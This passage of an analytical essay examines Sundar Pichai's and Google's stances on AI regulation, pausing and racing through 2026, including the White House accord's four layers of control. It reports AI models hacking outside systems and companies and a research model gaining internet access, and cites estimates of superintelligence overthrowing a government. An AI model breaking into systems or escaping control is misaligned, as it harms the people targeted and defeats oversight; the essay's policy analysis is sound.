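### State laws, China and New Delhi

With Congress slow to act, states wrote their own AI bills. Pichai told *Fox News Sunday* in November 2025 that more than 1,000 were moving through state legislatures and that the result could be a confusing patchwork, according to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress*. He wanted a national framework that would protect users while keeping American companies competitive. Fox Business headlined its report *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. Pichai had made much the same argument in 2020 about countries rather than states, but China had little part in it then.

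The figure of 1,000 bills overstates the burden on companies, because most bills never become law. The stock-analysis site AllMind AI counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 145 enacted. Those 145 laws are still a lot for a small company to follow. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made this point when he told Bloomberg TV that the states were "running in 50 different directions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). The burden of compliance is a weaker argument for exempting Google, which can afford the lawyers.

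Pichai gave the interview during a dispute over federal preemption, where a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump revived the idea that autumn, and leading members of his own party rejected it, according to Nusca (2025), in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*. The public may be better off if Congress replaces state laws with strong national rules, but a ban alone would leave nothing in their place. Pichai asked for a national standard but described its content only in general terms, so it is unclear how much protection it would give.

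At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Pichai asked governments to act as regulators, setting "important rules of the road" and addressing key risks, and as innovators, bringing AI into public services. *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026) has one sentence on the first role, followed by examples of the second. Uganda's government was using AI and satellite images to decide where to bring electricity first, and Memphis, Tennessee, was using AI scans of the road taken from buses to find potholes. Governments that adopt AI are also potential customers of Google, which may help explain why he said more about the second role.

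### The 2026 executive order

In May 2026, the hosts of Hard Fork had heard that Pichai was going to the White House for the signing of an executive order on AI. They asked him whether the government should see and approve new models before release, and whether that power might let it censor companies or slow them down.

Pichai said he would have to wait for the details, but that the approach "really balances innovation and oversight" and seemed prudent. In *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, he gave the example of a company discovering a cybersecurity flaw that attackers could use against a government agency, which would need time to prepare. He did not want the process to "overly slow things down", but said the balance might shift as the technology advanced. That remark is unusual for him because it implies he might accept tighter oversight later. He did not address the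 question about censorship.

Trump called off the 21 May signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had reportedly spoken with him beforehand (The Washington Times, 2026). He signed a lighter version on 2 June without a ceremony. The final order cut the government's early access to models from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

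Under the signed order, a developer can voluntarily ask the government whether a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks makes it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, according to the text quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. The Washington Times (2026) noted that officials cannot treat any of this as a licensing requirement, so developers do not need government approval to release a model. The White House also wrote that it is "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

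Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the shorter period as the industry's latest victory in its push against heavier oversight. Pichai, however, had publicly praised the plan before Trump weakened it. Google was also probably already doing most of what the order called for. Earlier in May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI to test their new frontier models, according to California Insider. In September, Pichai signed the White House accord, which was also voluntary.

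### Regulation on Google's terms

The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote in 2020 that technology executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". TNW went further and called Pichai's appeal for regulation a warning against it. Google's opposition to laws since then gives some support to both views.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if their failures led to catastrophic harm. Google opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. Google says it objects to such laws because a developer often has little knowledge of, or control over, how customers use a model, and so should not be held responsible when they misuse it. It argued similarly during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, saying the main duties should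 fall on companies that put a general-purpose model to a risky use.

This argument is fair when a bank uses a chatbot badly. It is much less convincing for dangerous abilities in the model itself, such as skill at hacking, because only the developer can test for those before anyone else has the model.

Google has been more direct than Pichai about preemption. In a 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked for federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state rules. It also complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and often ignored the harm that misguided regulation does to innovation and competitiveness. The submission does not contradict Pichai, who wrote in 2020 that rules should balance harms and opportunities, but its emphasis is very different from his statement that AI is "too important not to" regulate.

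There is also evidence that Google is willing to accept some limits on AI. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Walker said the code and the AI Act risked slowing Europe down by delaying approvals and exposing trade secrets. Meta refused to sign. Google has also endorsed several bipartisan bills in Congress on AI and work, but these are weaker evidence because they would measure AI's economic effects and support training without restricting what Google can build.

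Google made its most specific proposal in July 2026, shortly after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Walker described it in an interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, published in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker 2026). Industry would fund a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, overseen by a federal agency, to test the most capable models and set standards for them. Its closest precedent is FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry money would let the new organization pay computer scientists market salaries, and it could update its standards every few months, which isn't possible with a statute. Google proposes that existing laws, updated where needed, cover AI already in wide use.

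Walker also wanted to sort models by what they can do. Many laws sort them by the amount of computing used in training, which he called a poor test because small models are becoming so capable. This is a good criticism, and it applies to both SB 1047 and the AI Act. In making the proposal, he also accepted that some models need supervision because of their abilities, whatever their customers do with them, a point that Google's earlier objections tended to obscure.

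Frazier raised the concern that large companies would use such a body to keep out competitors. Walker agreed that its board and incentives would need care, and said the body would complement testing by classified government agencies and national laboratories rather than replace it. He left it to Congress and the administration to decide how the two would work together. That decision would determine, among other things, whether anyone could stop Google from releasing a model that failed testing.

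## What he says AI companies should do themselves

Pichai thinks AI companies should keep building more powerful models while agreeing on safety standards, letting outsiders check their work and avoiding a race with one another in the last stages before AGI. In 2023 he declined to commit Google to a pause, and he does not appear to have offered one since.

### The pause letter of 2023

In late March 2023, Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If companies did not quickly agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google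 CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*.

Pichai replied on the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March. He took the letter as a conversation starter and thought "the spirit of it is good". He granted that AI might cause disinformation at scale, and placed the destruction of humanity somewhere on "a spectrum of possibilities". But he was unsure how anyone would carry out a pause. When the hosts asked why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would mean if others carried on. "There is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved," he said. He also first used his line about regulating AI well in this interview, and repeated it in his op-ed that May.

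His reply describes a coordination problem. If every company would rather see everyone pause than everyone race, but would least like to pause alone, none will stop first. A government can solve this by requiring them all to pause at once.

That is a good argument against a pause by Google alone, but the signatories had asked for a joint pause, with governments stepping in if companies failed to agree. Their proposal already included the remedy that Pichai said was missing. He could have promised to stop if OpenAI and the others did, or backed a moratorium, but Mollman reports neither. Google would have risked very little by making a conditional promise, because it could have carried on as before if its rivals refused. The promise might have helped if they were waiting for someone to go first.

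### Racing and self-improvement

Hard Fork's hosts returned to the subject in May 2026, asking Pichai whether companies could safely build AI that rapidly improves itself, and whether he could see it coming. He answered only the second question. Google's coding tool Antigravity could build a simple operating system in 12 hours, which he said would take a person thousands of hours, but he saw this as one point on a continuum. He said of recursive self-improvement in the usual sense that "we aren't quite there yet" (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*).

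The hosts then asked whether there was a plan for getting there. Pichai said any responsible lab approaching such a moment would have a much broader conversation than an internal one. He added, "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI."

This is his clearest statement on racing, but he did not say whom Google would consult or what it would do if advised to stop. A continuum also has no obvious point at which to start consulting.

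Other parts of the interview show how hard it would be to avoid a race. Pichai admitted that Google was "a bit behind" on long coding tasks, called coding foundational to everything the company does, and said it was working hard to catch up. He said that 30 to 60 days in AI now look like five years. Coding is also one of the main skills an AI system needs to improve itself, so by hurrying to catch up, Google was racing toward the stages at which Pichai says companies must not race. He may think competition is fine until then, but in that case companies would have to stop racing just when winning seemed most valuable.

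On the Big Technology Podcast in October 2026, Pichai treated AI self-improvement partly as a reason to stay in front. As 龙 summarizes the argument, companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so a company with a mediocre model will probably build a worse successor. Pichai also argued that companies at the frontier see new abilities earlier and can prepare for them. Dominguez quotes him as saying that having enough computing power to invest in the frontier is "non-negotiable". The first argument is probably right, which makes a race harder to avoid. If better models build better models, even a small lead can grow, so every company has more reason to hurry.

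Google's accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development are hard to reconcile. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google credited the unusually good results of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But 龙 reports that Sergey Brin had described relying more on models to help develop models as one of Argon's core innovations. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International.

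These accounts may all be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so AI could help a lot and still only keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Either way, Pichai's promise of a broader conversation depends on someone at Google deciding that it is time to have it, and the company's senior people already describe the present quite differently.

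On the podcast he also said Google tries to keep its models safe with several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. One layer is research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Others are live monitoring, isolated test environments and controls for business customers. He thought the industry's next steps should include common standards and independent evaluators, which he compared to accounting rules and outside auditors.

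### The White House accord

A few weeks earlier, on 29 September 2026, Pichai had signed an outline of such a system, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new official name for AI. Trump also signed, as did Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the summit but did not sign, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

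*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the four layers of control that the signatories promised over their frontier models. The layers closely resemble the way large companies check their accounts.

| Layer | What each company promises | Closest equivalent in finance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that track a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking | Controls over spending and bookkeeping |
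| 2 | An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any problems | Internal audit |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator that tests whether the controls work | An accounting firm |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them | The board's audit committee |

The clause on hacking followed the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mascellino lists a similar case at Meta. Google had confirmed its own case in September, when The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

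The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. But the text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), contains no deadlines, penalties or common test that a model must pass, and it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. A company must fix the problems the auditors identify, but it need not stop training or delay a release while it does so. IANS notes that the accord creates no regulator. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry, but did not settle what powers the committee would have.

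"We have to make sure we are addressing the risks," Pichai said, adding that the president had asked the industry to step up. IANS reports that he also said the companies were adopting processes similar to the financial controls of major corporations.

The comparison is a good one, but the accord copies the structure of financial controls without their legal force or shared standards. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, yet its fraud went on for years before it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Chief executives of listed companies must now certify their accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones, and a public board inspects the auditors. Accountants also have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has reported its revenue correctly, whereas AI researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model is aligned.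 Pichai seems to accept that shared standards are missing, since he listed standards among the industry's next steps.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quoted two other critics. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that he thinks drives unsafe decisions. The article also noted that companies were already taking some of the promised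 steps.

Defenders argued that the accord leaves room to innovate. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan said it balances that freedom with regulation, and that innovation can make models safer. Trump argued that companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent failures. They do have some, but if a company's model hacks a stranger, the harm to the stranger may be much greater than the damage to the company's reputation.

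Zuckerberg defended the accord better, calling it "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to", according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). A stricter text might well have lost some of the six signatures, and an outside audit is worth having even when the company picks the auditor. Amodei also called the accord "a start", but as a reservation, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei's reading seems more accurate, because nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the audits are any good.

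Google did not sign the next agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google's reason is unclear. Outside testing is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since Pichai had already accepted outside audits in Washington. Google may have preferred not to get ahead of the American government, which did not sign either, but its American rivals signed anyway.

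### Whether to slow down

Two of those rivals did slow some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Altman told CNBC on the day of the accord that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", Rugaber and colleagues report. That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu.

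On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. No particular incident prompted the delay.

Christiano makes a stronger case for slowing down. He thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that otherwise China could steal a model while it was rapidly improving, and American companies could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He therefore sees competition with China as a reason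 to slow down, because a lead is not worth much if China can steal it. People usually cite that competition as a reason to hurry, as Trump did on the day of the accord.

He also thinks no single approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. More time would help to find a better one, though he hopes AI systems will solve much of the problem.

The case for continuing with controls starts from Pichai's point in 2023 that one company's pause does little if others carry on. Anthropic's six-week delay gives this some support. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But Anthropic also wanted the time for safety work, and the estimate does not measure how useful that work will be.

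Another argument is that a pause can come too early. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, has the tagline "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Public support for a pause may not last, so it might be better to save the pause for a more dangerous moment, but it is difficult to recognize that moment soon enough. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. They agreed that even a 20% chance justifies a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty.

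Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Companies have time to turn a vague accord into real audits if runaway self-improvement is as distant as Pichai thinks, but voluntary controls with no deadlines will probably come too late if Christiano is even roughly right.

Money is a weaker reason for Google to keep training new models than it might seem. In October, Google had too little computing power to serve all its customers, so a pause in training would free capacity that it could sell to them immediately. It would mainly lose its place at the frontier, which Pichai has described as non-negotiable.

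Pichai says Google is careful about releases. It took longer than usual to release Argon because it wanted to test and deploy the model carefully, and Dominguez quotes him as saying "we took our time with it". But delaying a launch is different from halting training, because a model can also be dangerous inside the company, as the break-ins during testing showed.

Pichai does not appear to have named any condition under which Google would stop. When Hard Fork's hosts asked him about a plan, he offered consultation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, lists abilities that call for stronger safeguards, but he did not mention it in his answer. Anthropic has been more specific, at least about releases, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Among Google's executives, Manyika has come closer than Pichai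 to naming a condition. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg in October that AI's capabilities should not outrun the management of its risks. Taken literally, that would require Google to stop if capabilities got ahead of risk management.
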